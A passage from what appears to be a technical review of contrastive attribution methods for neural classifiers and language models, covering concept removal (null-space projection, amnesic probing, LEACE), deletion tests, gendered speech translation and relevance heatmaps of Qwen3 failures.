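This doesn't explain every failure. Three of the tasks were hard to interpret with any method, and gradient methods tended to get worse as models grew. The experiment also doesn't test contrast itself, because Ye and colleagues adopted the contrastive versions of erasure, gradient norm and gradient × input based on Yin and Neubig's results.

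A better safeguard is to measure whether the cue changes the output for each item. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does this in a study of models' explanations of themselves. It asks each question with and without a sentence in which an authority endorses a particular wrong answer. The flip rate is how much more often the model chooses that answer when the sentence is present. Because the endorsed answer is always wrong, the model can't have moved towards it by working out the right one. The staining test could be strengthened similarly, by swapping the prefixes on test examples and scoring explanations only where the label changes.

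Another test varies how much the model relies on the cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains image classifiers with a shortcut added to between 0% and 100% of the images and measures each classifier's reliance on it by the difference in accuracy with and without the shortcut. As this reliance grows, attributions to the real content of the images should shrink. The study covers ordinary concept attributions, but its design would also show whether contrastive scores follow a cue of moderate strength, which the 2021 test could not.

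### Recent tests of the margin and of known circuits

*TRACE* (2026) tests attributions in models that answer yes-or-no questions about sound recordings. It uses Shapley values to divide the logit margin of "yes" over "no" among parts of the input. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the margin when that part is added to different combinations of the others. The experimenters know which sound each question is about, so they can check whether the attribution to that sound favours the correct answer.

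The sign was often wrong when the correct answer was "no". In one comparison the net attribution to the target sound was slightly positive, at +0.019, and only two of the five models had the expected sign. For questions about the order of sounds, the results also separate right answers from wrong ones:

| Correct answer | Net attribution when the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
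| yes | +0.166 | −0.026 |
| no | −0.051 | +0.112 |

In all four cases the sign matches the model's answer. A faithful attribution of the margin should do this even when the model is wrong, so comparing the sign with the correct answer tests the model's use of the sound as much as it tests the attribution method.

The most secure way to know the right answer is to build the network around a known computation. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), no established method produces a provably correct circuit (the set of components that carry out a task) for a real transformer. InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial transformers, starts from short programs. A compiler turns each program into transformer weights, and a second transformer learns to carry out the same computation with more natural-looking weights. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers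 in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains that this training penalises contributions from components outside the intended circuit, which addresses the worry that the model solves the task in another way.

The first study uses these models to train a system that locates circuits. The second uses 84 circuits with 163 annotated components to test whether language-model agents can describe what components do. The same models could test methods that divide a margin among layers and heads, by checking whether the components with large scores belong to the circuit. They would be less useful for testing explanations in terms of input words, because a list of the right components does not by itself show which part of the input favoured the fact over the foil.

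## Removing words and concepts from trained text classifiers

Jacovi and colleagues also studied classifiers trained on unaltered data, with no planted cues. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa-large model for natural language inference and another to predict the 27 professions in BIOS. They could test words by masking them, but for most concepts they had to edit the hidden representation, so the interpretation of those results depends on how the editing works.

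### Null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the iterative form of null-space projection that the 2021 paper uses to remove concepts. It requires texts labelled for the concept, such as biographies labelled by gender, and has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from h.
2. Take the direction r of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, and subtract the component of every h along it: h′ = h − (r·h)r. The probe can no longer tell the texts apart.
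3. Train a new probe on the edited representations, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

One round of projection is usually not enough, because weaker traces of the concept remain in other directions. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 probes to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies.

Since the last layer is linear, the effect of a removal on the logit margin follows directly:

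u·h′ = u·h − (u·r)(r·h)

The margin falls by (u·r)(r·h). The first factor depends only on the classifier and the probe, and measures how much more the direction r counts for the fact than for the foil. The second measures how strongly r is present in the text. If either factor is zero, the margin stays the same. In the dentist example, the "health care" concept has r = (1, 1, 0)/√2, so u·r is about 0.71 and r·h about 3.54, which gives the fall of 2.5 calculated earlier. Each new direction is orthogonal to the previous ones, so the total fall after several rounds is the sum of these products, one for each direction.

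### Amnesic probing

A probe can often detect a property that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed removing the property and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They used two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, since any large edit may harm the model. The second gives the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrains the layers that follow. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

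They tested this on BERT, which predicts words with about 94% accuracy when it can see them in the input:

| Property removed | Accuracy of a probe before removal | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

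A probe can easily detect the start of a phrase, but removing this information does not hurt BERT's performance. The result for syntactic dependency is less clear, because the method removed 738 directions, and removing random directions instead did almost as much damage.

Jacovi and colleagues apply the same removal to the input of the last layer and measure how much the fact's share falls. They note that the removal erases only linear information, so if nothing changes, one can conclude only that the last layer did not use the concept, though an earlier layer may have. They report neither of the two controls for their own concepts.

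### Overlap and negation in sentence inference

Earlier research had found that models for natural language inference exploit shortcuts. They tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and contradiction when the hypothesis contains a negation. Some can guess the label without seeing the first sentence, the premise. Jacovi and colleagues asked which alternative label each shortcut helps rule out.

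| Concept | Fact | Effect against one foil | Effect against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, MultiNLI | entailment | contradiction: 0.006 | neutral: 0.433 |
| Hypothesis only, MultiNLI | entailment | contradiction: −0.005 | neutral: −0.031 |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI | entailment | contradiction: 0.505 | neutral: 0.463 |
| Negation | contradiction | entailment: 0.195 | neutral: 0.051 |

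A pair has word overlap if every content word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Removing this concept greatly reduces the model's preference for entailment over neutral, but hardly affects its preference for entailment over contradiction. This matches the model's predictions on such pairs, which are 64.4% entailment, 29.2% contradiction and 6.3% neutral.

The hypothesis-only concept marks the pairs that a second model classified correctly from the hypothesis alone. Removing it has almost no effect on MultiNLI but a large one on SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that SNLI hypotheses may reveal more about the label. Another possible explanation is that the removal destroyed the whole margin. By the formula, a confident share close to 1 would then fall to 0.5, and the effect would be about 0.5 against both foils. Removing random directions would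 have helped to rule this out.

Null-space projection gave inconclusive results for negation, so two authors rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand. Half came from pairs the model labelled entailment and half from pairs it labelled neutral. They tried to add a negation without changing the meaning. For example, they turned "The street is crowded" into "The street is not empty". Because the edit adds the concept, the positive numbers in the table are best read as increases in contradiction's share. The model used negation as evidence for contradiction mainly against entailment and much less against neutral.

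### Explaining an error

When a classifier makes a mistake, the correct label can serve as the foil. For example, one BIOS text describes a medical student who blames herself after a patient dies under her care. The model predicted "physician", but the correct label is "surgeon". With no particular foil, masking "top medicine" affected the prediction most, but this is a poor reason to prefer "physician" to "surgeon", since surgeons study medicine too. With "surgeon" as the foil, "patients died" ranked first.

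The second answer is more useful to a developer, who can ask why the model associates dying patients with physicians more than with surgeons. It also raises doubts about the label, because the student seems to be neither. In a similar case from SNLI, the premise describes men trying to score in a soccer match, and the hypothesis describes some men watching a match in a bar. The model's answer, neutral, counts as an error, but "bar" is a sensible reason for preferring neutral to entailment. Jacovi and colleagues propose that contrastive explanations could help find mislabelled examples. They picked these cases as illustrations and do not measure how often the correct label leads to a better explanation.

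### Gender in biographies

The BIOS classifier reached 87.5% accuracy on test data. Jacovi and colleagues had dropped a 28th profession, "model", partly because its examples included a "model vegetarian" and a "model of tenacity and perseverance". They then removed gender from the representations and looked for the pairs of professions with the largest effects:

| Fact rather than foil | Effect | Men in each profession | Sign of u·r |
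|---|---|---|---|
| paralegal rather than attorney | 0.804 | 9% and 62% | − |
| professor rather than teacher | 0.225 | 55% and 41% | + |
| accountant rather than psychologist | 0.108 | 63% and 37% | + |
| nurse rather than physician | 0.084 | 9% and 47% | − |
| teacher rather than poet | 0.072 | 41% and 53% | − |

Here r points towards "male", so a plus sign means that evidence of a male subject favours the fact, and a minus sign means that it favours the foil. In all five pairs, this evidence favours the profession with more men. The size of the effect does not follow the difference in percentages. The effect is smaller for nurses and physicians, whose percentages differ by 38 points, than for professors and teachers, whose percentages differ by 14.

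The sign of the effect is harder to interpret, and Jacovi and colleagues do not treat it as meaningful when they remove a concept this way. For "paralegal" against "attorney", u·r is negative. A woman's biography tends to have a negative r·h, so the product is positive and removing gender weakens the case for "paralegal". For a man's biography, r·h is usually positive, so the same removal strengthens that case. The sign of the effect therefore depends on the gender of the person described as well as the classifier's weights, whereas the sign of u·r depends only on the classifier and the probe. The projection also sets r·h to 0 for every text, and there is no guarantee that 0 is a neutral point between men and women.

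An average effect of 0.804 implies a change of decision. The share can't start above 1, so on average it must have ended below 0.2, with the classifier strongly favouring "attorney". Removing a concept that merely helped "paralegal" could have this effect if the rest of the text favoured "attorney", but so could removing much more than gender.

### Names and pronouns

Masking names and pronouns is a more limited intervention. For "paralegal" predictions, its largest effects are 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" and 1.2 points against "accountant". The model therefore uses names and pronouns mostly to separate paralegals from attorneys, a related profession with far more men.

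For the same pair, removing gender from h had almost eight times this effect. Masking leaves indirect signs of gender in the text. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a study of biographies without names and pronouns. The difference between how often classifiers recognised women and men in a profession still had a correlation of 0.71 with the percentage of women in it. The projection may have had a larger effect because it removed evidence of gender that masking missed, as well as unrelated evidence that it removed by mistake.

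The sign of the effect is easier to interpret with masking, because masking deletes specific words from the text. In biographies labelled "attorney", names and pronouns on average slightly favoured "paralegal", with an effect of −0.22 points. This average includes men, whose pronouns presumably favour "attorney", as well as women. It also gives more weight to close decisions, where the share changes most easily, and these may more often involve women.

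Saturation could explain the tiny effects against distant foils, such as the 0.019 points for "paralegal" against "composer". The larger the margin was before masking, the further it had to fall to produce that effect:

| Margin before masking | Fall needed for an effect of 0.019 points |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.5 |

By comparison, a fall of about 0.8 from a margin of 2 lowers the share by the 10.5 points found against "attorney". These calculations are for a single text, not an average, but they show that names and pronouns could change the margin over "composer" more than the margin over "attorney" and still have almost no effect on the share.

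The published rankings also suggest saturation. "Composer" is among the three foils with the smallest effects for five of the six professions listed; for the sixth, "rapper", it has the second-largest effect. For "nurse", the smallest effect is against "paralegal", at 0.067 points, followed by "composer", at 0.105. The "paralegal" result would make sense if gender were decisive, since both professions have 9% men, but "composer" is a distant foil and gives nearly the same result. Saturation probably explains much of the lower end of these rankings.

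### The projection on its own

Jacovi and colleagues also used the contrastive projection without removing any words or concepts. For "attorney" predictions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence was 2.195 with "paralegal" as the foil and 0.528 with "DJ". They interpret a small divergence as a sign that the distinction between fact and foil dominates the decision. On this reading, the model's "attorney" predictions depend more on distinguishing attorneys from DJs than from paralegals.

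There may be a simpler explanation, which follows from the formula but is not in the paper. After the projection, the logit of class k is (u·h)(w_k·u)/(u·u). Suppose the weight vectors are orthogonal and have the same length, and let m be the margin. The fact then has a logit of m/2, the foil −m/2 and each of the other 25 professions 0. If m is small, the fact's logit is only slightly above those of the 25, and most of the probability moves to them, whereas if m is large, the fact keeps most of its probability.

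We can calculate the divergence by also assuming that, before the projection, the other 25 professions all had logits 12 below the fact's:

| Margin over the foil | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.3 |

The values in the paper's table range from 0.528 to 4.680, which corresponds to margins of roughly 6 to 11 here. "DJ" may have a low divergence simply because the model assigns it very little probability for an attorney's biography.

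For each of six professions, the paper lists the three foils with the largest divergence and the three with the largest positive effects from masking names and pronouns. Of the 18 foils in the divergence lists, 12 also appear in the masking list for the same profession, when random choice would give about two. Small margins would explain this overlap, because they increase both measures.

The second pattern is that the divergence changes when "attorney" and "paralegal" swap roles as fact and foil. It is 4.680 for texts labelled "paralegal" and 2.195 for texts labelled "attorney". The projection is the same in both cases, since reversing u doesn't change the line it defines, so the difference must come from the texts. It would arise if the labelled occupation usually led the other by a smaller margin in the paralegal texts. Real weight vectors won't be exactly orthogonal, so margins may not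 fully explain the divergences. Plotting each pair's divergence against its average margin would show how much the margins leave unexplained.

### What a removal takes with it

After null-space projection, a nonlinear classifier can still detect a concept that linear classifiers cannot. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors until a linear classifier predicted it with 49.3% accuracy, no better than guessing, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. This matters less when the concept is removed just before the last layer, because that layer is linear.

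More seriously, removing a concept also removes features correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may rely on such features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes trained to maximize the margin between examples with and without the concept. If task features help separate the most difficult examples, using them widens the margin, so the probe gives them some weight.

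Removing a concept with an imperfect probe can make a classifier depend on that concept even if it ignored it before. Let h = (t, c), where t is evidence for the task and c is the concept, and let u = (1, 0), so that the classifier ignores c. A perfect probe would find r = (0, 1), and removing the concept would leave the margin unchanged because u·r = 0. Suppose instead that the probe finds r = (0.6, 0.8) because t and c are correlated. Two texts with h = (1, 2) and h = (1, −2) both start with a margin of 1. After the removal, their margins are −0.32 and 1.6, so the first decision flips.

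Kumar and colleagues observed this kind of damage in a setting close to that of the 2021 paper. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI to recognise contradictions, using only examples with the same value of a negation concept so that the classifier would not learn to use it. Removing negation should therefore have had no effect, but null-space projection eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used to remove negation. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

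Stopping earlier does not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, stopping when task accuracy began to fall left the classifier more dependent on the unwanted concept than before. The random-direction control might not reveal the problem, because removing useful task features is likely to do more damage than removing random directions, whether or not the model used the concept.

The result for word overlap is open to this objection. Most pairs with overlap are entailments, so a probe for overlap can use the same information the classifier uses to recognise entailment. Removing that information would also reduce the preference for entailment over neutral, so the effect of 0.433 could come from removing either overlap or entailment information.

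### Later ways of removing a concept

Later methods remove far fewer directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projects out the difference between the average representations of two groups, and finds that this single projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection. It attributes most of the extra effects of the later rounds to the loss of dimensions.

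*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average representation. It then derives the edit that makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For part of speech in BERT, this edit removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for null-space projection. The edit is the same for every distance defined by an inner product, so unlike null-space projection, it does not depend on the coordinates in which the network stores its representations.

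Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments. With null-space projection, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did in two of three cases. With mean projection or LEACE, removing the property always lowered accuracy more. The estimated importance of a property also changed. Removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.0% with null-space projection but only to 90.2% with LEACE. The concept effects reported in 2021 might also shrink if measured with these newer methods.

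LEACE doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. For a concept with two groups, its formula implies that the margin falls by

(u·d) · dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where d is the difference between the two groups' average representations, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. The fraction after u·d measures how far the text lies from the average in the direction of one group. The first factor, u·d, is the difference between the groups' average margins. Suppose that a classifier recognises paralegals and attorneys perfectly without using gender. Since most paralegals in BIOS are women, women's biographies will still have a higher average margin for "paralegal" over "attorney". LEACE removes this difference and so changes the margins, even though the classifier never used gender.

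Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this with SPLICE (now usually called SPLINCE), which removes the concept but preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. They show that preserving this covariance makes no difference if the last layer is retrained without regularization, but generally does if the layer stays fixed, as it must when we want to explain an existing model. SPLICE's definition creates a drawback for such explanations. If the task labels are professions, it keeps each profession's average representation the same, so the average change in the margin over all paralegals' biographies would be zero, however much the classifier relied on gender. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats LEACE and SPLICE as special cases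 of a more general framework.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a task and a concept are associated, hiding the concept from linear classifiers both in the whole dataset and within each task label removes all linear information about the task. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the average differences between concept groups with the same task label. In tests on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, it recovered most of the task performance that ordinary LEACE had lost.

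A version for BIOS would compare female paralegals with male paralegals and female attorneys with male attorneys. This would come closer to testing whether gender itself affects the decision, though women and men in the same profession may also describe different kinds of work. Ravfogel and colleagues tried something similar in 2020 by training each probe on a single, randomly chosen profession.

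Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept. They also suggest changing the text instead of the representation where possible, as the 2021 paper did for negation. The negation result is the most reliable of that paper's concept results because it does not depend on a probe, although it used few sentences and some of the edits were imperfect. One edit replaced a couple "touching each other" with a couple "not far away from each other", which changes the meaning as well as adding a negation.

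## Deletion tests and failure analysis on recent models

Planted cues and grammar rules let researchers check an explanation against a known correct answer, but only for inputs chosen to have one. A deletion test doesn't need a known answer, so researchers can run it on any model and input. They rank the parts of an input by an explanation's scores, remove the highest-ranked parts and check whether the output changes as the scores predict.

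### What to measure and what to compare

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) says that the tester should remove only parts that could have received an attribution score, hold everything else fixed, and measure the same quantity that the explanation attributed. An explanation of a logit margin therefore has to be tested on that margin. If the explanation concerns a whole generated passage, the tester removes words from the prompt and rescores the original passage instead of generating a new one, which the explanation doesn't cover.

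The choice of quantity can decide the result. In the dentist example, an explanation of the "dentist" logit ranks the medical feature first, while an explanation of the margin over "surgeon" ranks the teeth feature first:

| Feature removed | Logit of "dentist" | Margin over "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 1 |
| medical | 2 | 1 |
| teeth | 6 | −1 |

Each ranking does best on the quantity it was designed to explain. If a contrastive ranking beats an ordinary one on the margin, the two explanations differ, but the ordinary one may still be faithful to the logit. Comparing each ranking with a random one is a fairer test of whether its scores contain any information.

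Contrastive scores also have signs, which allow a stricter test. Removing the parts of an input that support the foil should raise the margin. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because damaging an input tends to make a network less confident.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show why the random comparison is necessary. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and measured how much of the model's prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of equal size. They tested seven language models on four English datasets, with two attribution methods. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the explanation's tokens preserved less of the prediction than random tokens more than half the time. Most of these were gradient explanations that gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

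The results also depend on how tokens are removed. For Llama-3.2 on natural language inference, attention scores beat 86.4% of the random sets when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only when tokens are removed in the same way. The tests also use only the order of the scores. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), this puts methods that spread their scores over many words at a disadvantage, because a little noise can change the order. The paper uses this to explain its own method's weaker results.

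### Removing concepts from an image classifier

Visser and colleagues tested their concept scores on a ResNet50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed concepts in two ways. The first sets a concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the activation from the remaining concepts. The second subtracts the component along the concept's direction from the original activation, without rebuilding it.

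The two concepts in the dentist example show how the results can differ:

| Concept removed | Score against "surgeon" | Fall in margin after rebuilding | Fall in margin after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental practice | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Operating theatre | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If only linear steps follow the concept layer, the fall after rebuilding always equals the score, so this version of the test can't fail. Subtraction gives different sizes because both concepts include the medical feature, so removing one also removes part of the other. However, if the activations have no negative entries, the sign still always matches for any single concept. These consequences follow from the formulas and are not in the paper. Since agreement in sign is largely built in, the informative result is whether the ranking puts the concepts with the largest effects first.

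When the choice was between a beagle and an English foxhound, concepts with positive scores preserved or increased the beagle's margin, and concepts with negative scores moved it towards the foxhound. Visser and colleagues then repeated the subtraction test on 202 pairs of classes, removing two concepts at a time. The concepts chosen by the contrastive scores changed the margin more than random concepts or those with the highest ordinary importance. The advantage over ordinary importance was greatest among concepts that favoured the foil, where one would expect contrast to help most because ordinary importance scores are never negative.

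Another experiment checked whether the top concepts affect the chosen pair or a broader distinction, such as dogs against everything else. ImageNet's classes belong to a tree of categories, so a foil can be a close relative of the fact or a distant one. For each of 12 classes, Visser and colleagues chose foils at increasing distances, altered the top two concepts and calculated

specificity = |change in pair margin| / (|change in pair margin| + |change in group margin|)

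The group margin compares all the classes in a category with all those outside it. A specificity of 0.5 means that both margins changed equally. For the beagle and the foxhound, specificity was lower when the category was "dog" or "carnivore", because altering the concepts also removed evidence that the two breeds share. Specificity tended to rise across the classes tested as the foil became more distant.

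Part of this trend might appear with any concepts. Similar classes often have similar weight vectors, which makes u short, so any change to the activation has little effect on the margin between them. Running the same experiment with random concepts would show how much of the trend is due to the ranking.

The sizes of the scores remain less certain than their order and signs, because ten concepts per class only approximate each activation.

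*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. Such an explanation passes a deletion test by definition, but the new prediction can be any other class, so the user can't choose the foil.

### A speaker's gender in translated speech

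English speakers can say "I am curious" without indicating their gender, but an Italian translation needs either the feminine "curiosa" or the masculine "curioso". In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of a recording lead a speech translation model to choose one form over the other. They divided each recording's spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time, into small regions, hid random selections of these regions 20,000 times, and averaged the effect on the two words.

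They compared two ways of scoring the effect, where p′ is a word's probability with some regions hidden:

difference = [p(fact) − p′(fact)] − [p(foil) − p′(foil)]

relative = p(fact)/[p(fact) + p(foil)] − p′(fact)/[p′(fact) + p′(foil)]

The relative score is the contrastive effect that Jacovi and colleagues introduced. A made-up case shows how it differs from the difference score:

| Hidden region | p(curiosa) | p(curioso) | Difference | Relative |
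|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.01 | | |
| the word "curious" | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0 |
| cues in the voice | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Hiding the word "curious" makes both gendered forms ten times less likely, so the word has no effect on the choice of gender. The difference score still ranks it above the voice, because the foil's probability is too small for its fall to offset the fall in the fact's probability. On real recordings translated into French, the correlation with ordinary, non-contrastive scores was 0.93 for difference scores and 0.33 for relative scores.

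Conti and colleagues credit the difference score to Yin and Neubig, but the problem comes from applying it to probabilities. With logits, the same subtraction gives the fall in the margin, which in this example is 0 for the word and about 3.4 for the voice. The result is therefore not an argument against attributing the logit margin.

Comparing whole words also requires care, because these models produce words in pieces. In one sentence, the model produced the Italian "studentessa" (a female student) as "studente" plus "ssa". Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces gave 0.899 for "studentessa" and 0.908 for the masculine "studente", so the foil appeared more probable than the word the model produced. But most of the probability of "studente" came from its use as the start of "studentessa". After Conti and colleagues corrected for this, its probability was 0.004. Few cases changed this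 much, so the correction made little difference to the averages.

The deletion test removed the highest-scoring regions and had the model translate again. The new translation might contain neither the original form nor the foil, so the test used two measures. Coverage is the percentage of cases in which the model still produced one of the two forms, and the flip rate is how often it switched to the foil in those cases. The main experiment used 975 French words referring to the speaker, taken from translated TED talks.

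Coverage fell below 20% after removing 2% of the recording by difference score, but was still above 30% after removing 20% by relative score. This suggests that regions with high relative scores matter less for producing the word at all. Removing the top 5% by relative score changed more than 70% of the remaining feminine words to masculine, while the flip rate for masculine words levelled off at about 30%.

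Conti and colleagues suggest that the masculine form may be the model's default. If nothing in the recording triggers that form, the recording contains no evidence to remove. The gap was smaller in models with another architecture, where removing 10% flipped 30% to 60% of words of either gender. Those models were also much less accurate on feminine forms before the deletions.

If damaged audio makes the model default to the masculine form, removing other regions could also flip feminine words, which would complicate the feminine result as well. The reported curves only compare the two scores with each other, so ruling this out would require removing random regions of the same size. The flip rate also excludes cases where the model stopped producing either form.

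### Finding a foil for a wrong answer

When a language model fails a task, its answer may be thousands of tokens long, and there is usually no obvious foil. Tan and colleagues reduced each failure to a choice between two tokens. Their fact is the first token that takes the answer off a correct path, and their foil must put the answer back on a correct path when substituted there. They also required the fact's logit to be more than 1 higher than the foil's, which makes the fact at least 2.7 times as probable.

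They studied failures of two small models from the open Qwen3 family on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |

Four larger language models proposed which token was the first wrong one, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, two or more models picked exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%. Even a small disagreement can matter, because the attribution at a different position explains a different choice.

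Finding a foil was harder. Tan and colleagues looked for one among the model's ten most probable tokens, then among those of a larger Qwen3 model, and finally chose one by hand. They excluded about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because no token could repair the answer. The choice among plausible foils mattered less. When they tried three other foils in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the error stayed the same.

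The usable cases are therefore failures that a single token can repair, such as writing a forbidden comma. A misunderstanding that develops over several sentences is unlikely to qualify, and Tan and colleagues leave such errors to future work. Their results can show that some failures have a readable explanation, but not what proportion do.

The number of cases included in the results is also unclear. The percentages in the table imply about 55 usable cases for IFEval, 53 for EvalPlus and 37 for MATH, but an appendix gives totals of 21, 19 and 17.

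### Reading the heatmaps

Tan and colleagues computed an AttnLRP heatmap for each usable failure, and two of the researchers judged whether it explained the error. They found that it did in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Tracing relevance between layers explained some of the remaining errors.

The most common pattern was that a relevant token had too little influence. In one IFEval case, the user asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and adds a comma, where " and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the instruction should count against the comma, but the heatmap shows no such effect for Qwen3-0.6B, while the effect is clear in Qwen3-4B.

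In other cases, an irrelevant token has too much influence. One coding task is to return the even digits between two numbers, which may be given in either order. The model writes "range(a" instead of "range(min", and the heatmap attributes much of this choice to an earlier "(a".

These labels depend on which tokens the reader thinks should have mattered. If a model breaks an instruction, the instruction evidently had too little influence on the choice, so calling it underweighted may add little to the description of the error. The heatmap is more informative when it shows what outweighed the instruction. Readers could also check their judgement by labelling heatmaps of both correct and incorrect answers without knowing which are which.

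The two annotators initially agreed on the kind of pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 83% of the EvalPlus cases. Labels can still misdescribe what the model did even when the annotators agree on them.

Heatmaps of generated text can also mislead because the model's own earlier tokens are part of the input for the next one, so they can receive relevance too. In an experiment by Nguyen on short answers to factual questions, these tokens received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. The question may have shaped those earlier tokens, so its lower share doesn't mean it mattered less to the answer as a whole. The heatmaps of Tan and colleagues have the same limit, because they explain one choice given everything already written.

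The method was least successful in mathematics, where a substantial fraction of the errors remained unexplained even after tracing relevance between layers. In one case, the model had written "1.4" as the start of 1.0175²⁰, which is about 1.41, and continued with "0" instead of "1". No word in the problem is responsible for that digit, and the error probably arose in the model's arithmetic. Tan and colleagues expect that explaining it would require tracing individual neurons.

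They also looked for types of failure in the internal traces of 23 cases that the heatmaps had not explained. Grouping the cases by how relevance built up across layers gave three clusters, but the clusters had almost no relation to where the relevance came from. They found no clear classification of failures, though the largest shifts in relevance tended to occur in the last six to eight layers.

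### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval cases that Qwen3-0.6B had failed. In most cases, the larger models had a smaller or negative margin for the wrong token. On average, the relevance of the instruction did not count against the wrong token in the smallest model, but it clearly did in the larger ones. Where the larger models still made the error, the distribution of relevance stayed nearly the same.

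They found a similar change during the training of another open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. They collected failures after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on example answers and followed the same pairs of tokens through later checkpoints. The margin for the wrong token fell steadily. Relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly in the task description and the model's own earlier tokens, and less in the instruction.

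Tan and colleagues take these shifts as evidence that larger models and further training bring real improvements. But they chose every case because the starting model had failed it, so almost any other model should do better on average. Total relevance should also fall with the margin, because relevance scores are shares of the margin. The more informative finding is which part of the prompt changes in relevance. An equal number of cases that the smaller model got right would provide a useful comparison.

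### Masking about two tokens

In an appendix to the Qwen3 study, Tan and colleagues report a deletion test on 60 failures chosen at random from the usable cases of all four benchmarks. They ranked the input tokens by relevance and masked them one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Attribution method | Average number of tokens masked | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
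| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, another form of relevance propagation | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The small numbers suggest that both forms of relevance propagation find tokens on which the error depends. This is most impressive for GAIA2, whose inputs average more than 12,000 tokens. IFEval prompts average only 54 tokens, so masking two removes a noticeable part of the prompt.

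The appendix doesn't compare the results with a random ranking, so we don't know how many randomly chosen tokens would have to be deleted to remove the errors. The test also counts any new first choice as a success, even if it is another mistake. By Nguyen's rule, a test of these explanations should measure the margin between the wrong token and the chosen foil.

Tan and colleagues suggest using such rankings to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite. The masking test supports using them to find candidates, but masking a word is different from rewriting it. A better prompt would also have to produce a correct answer, which the test does not check.

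### Asking the model for its contrast

Language models can also generate explanations of why they rejected an alternative, and using these would be much easier than taking measurements. Rastogi (2026) tested such explanations in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* by adding what was missing according to the model.

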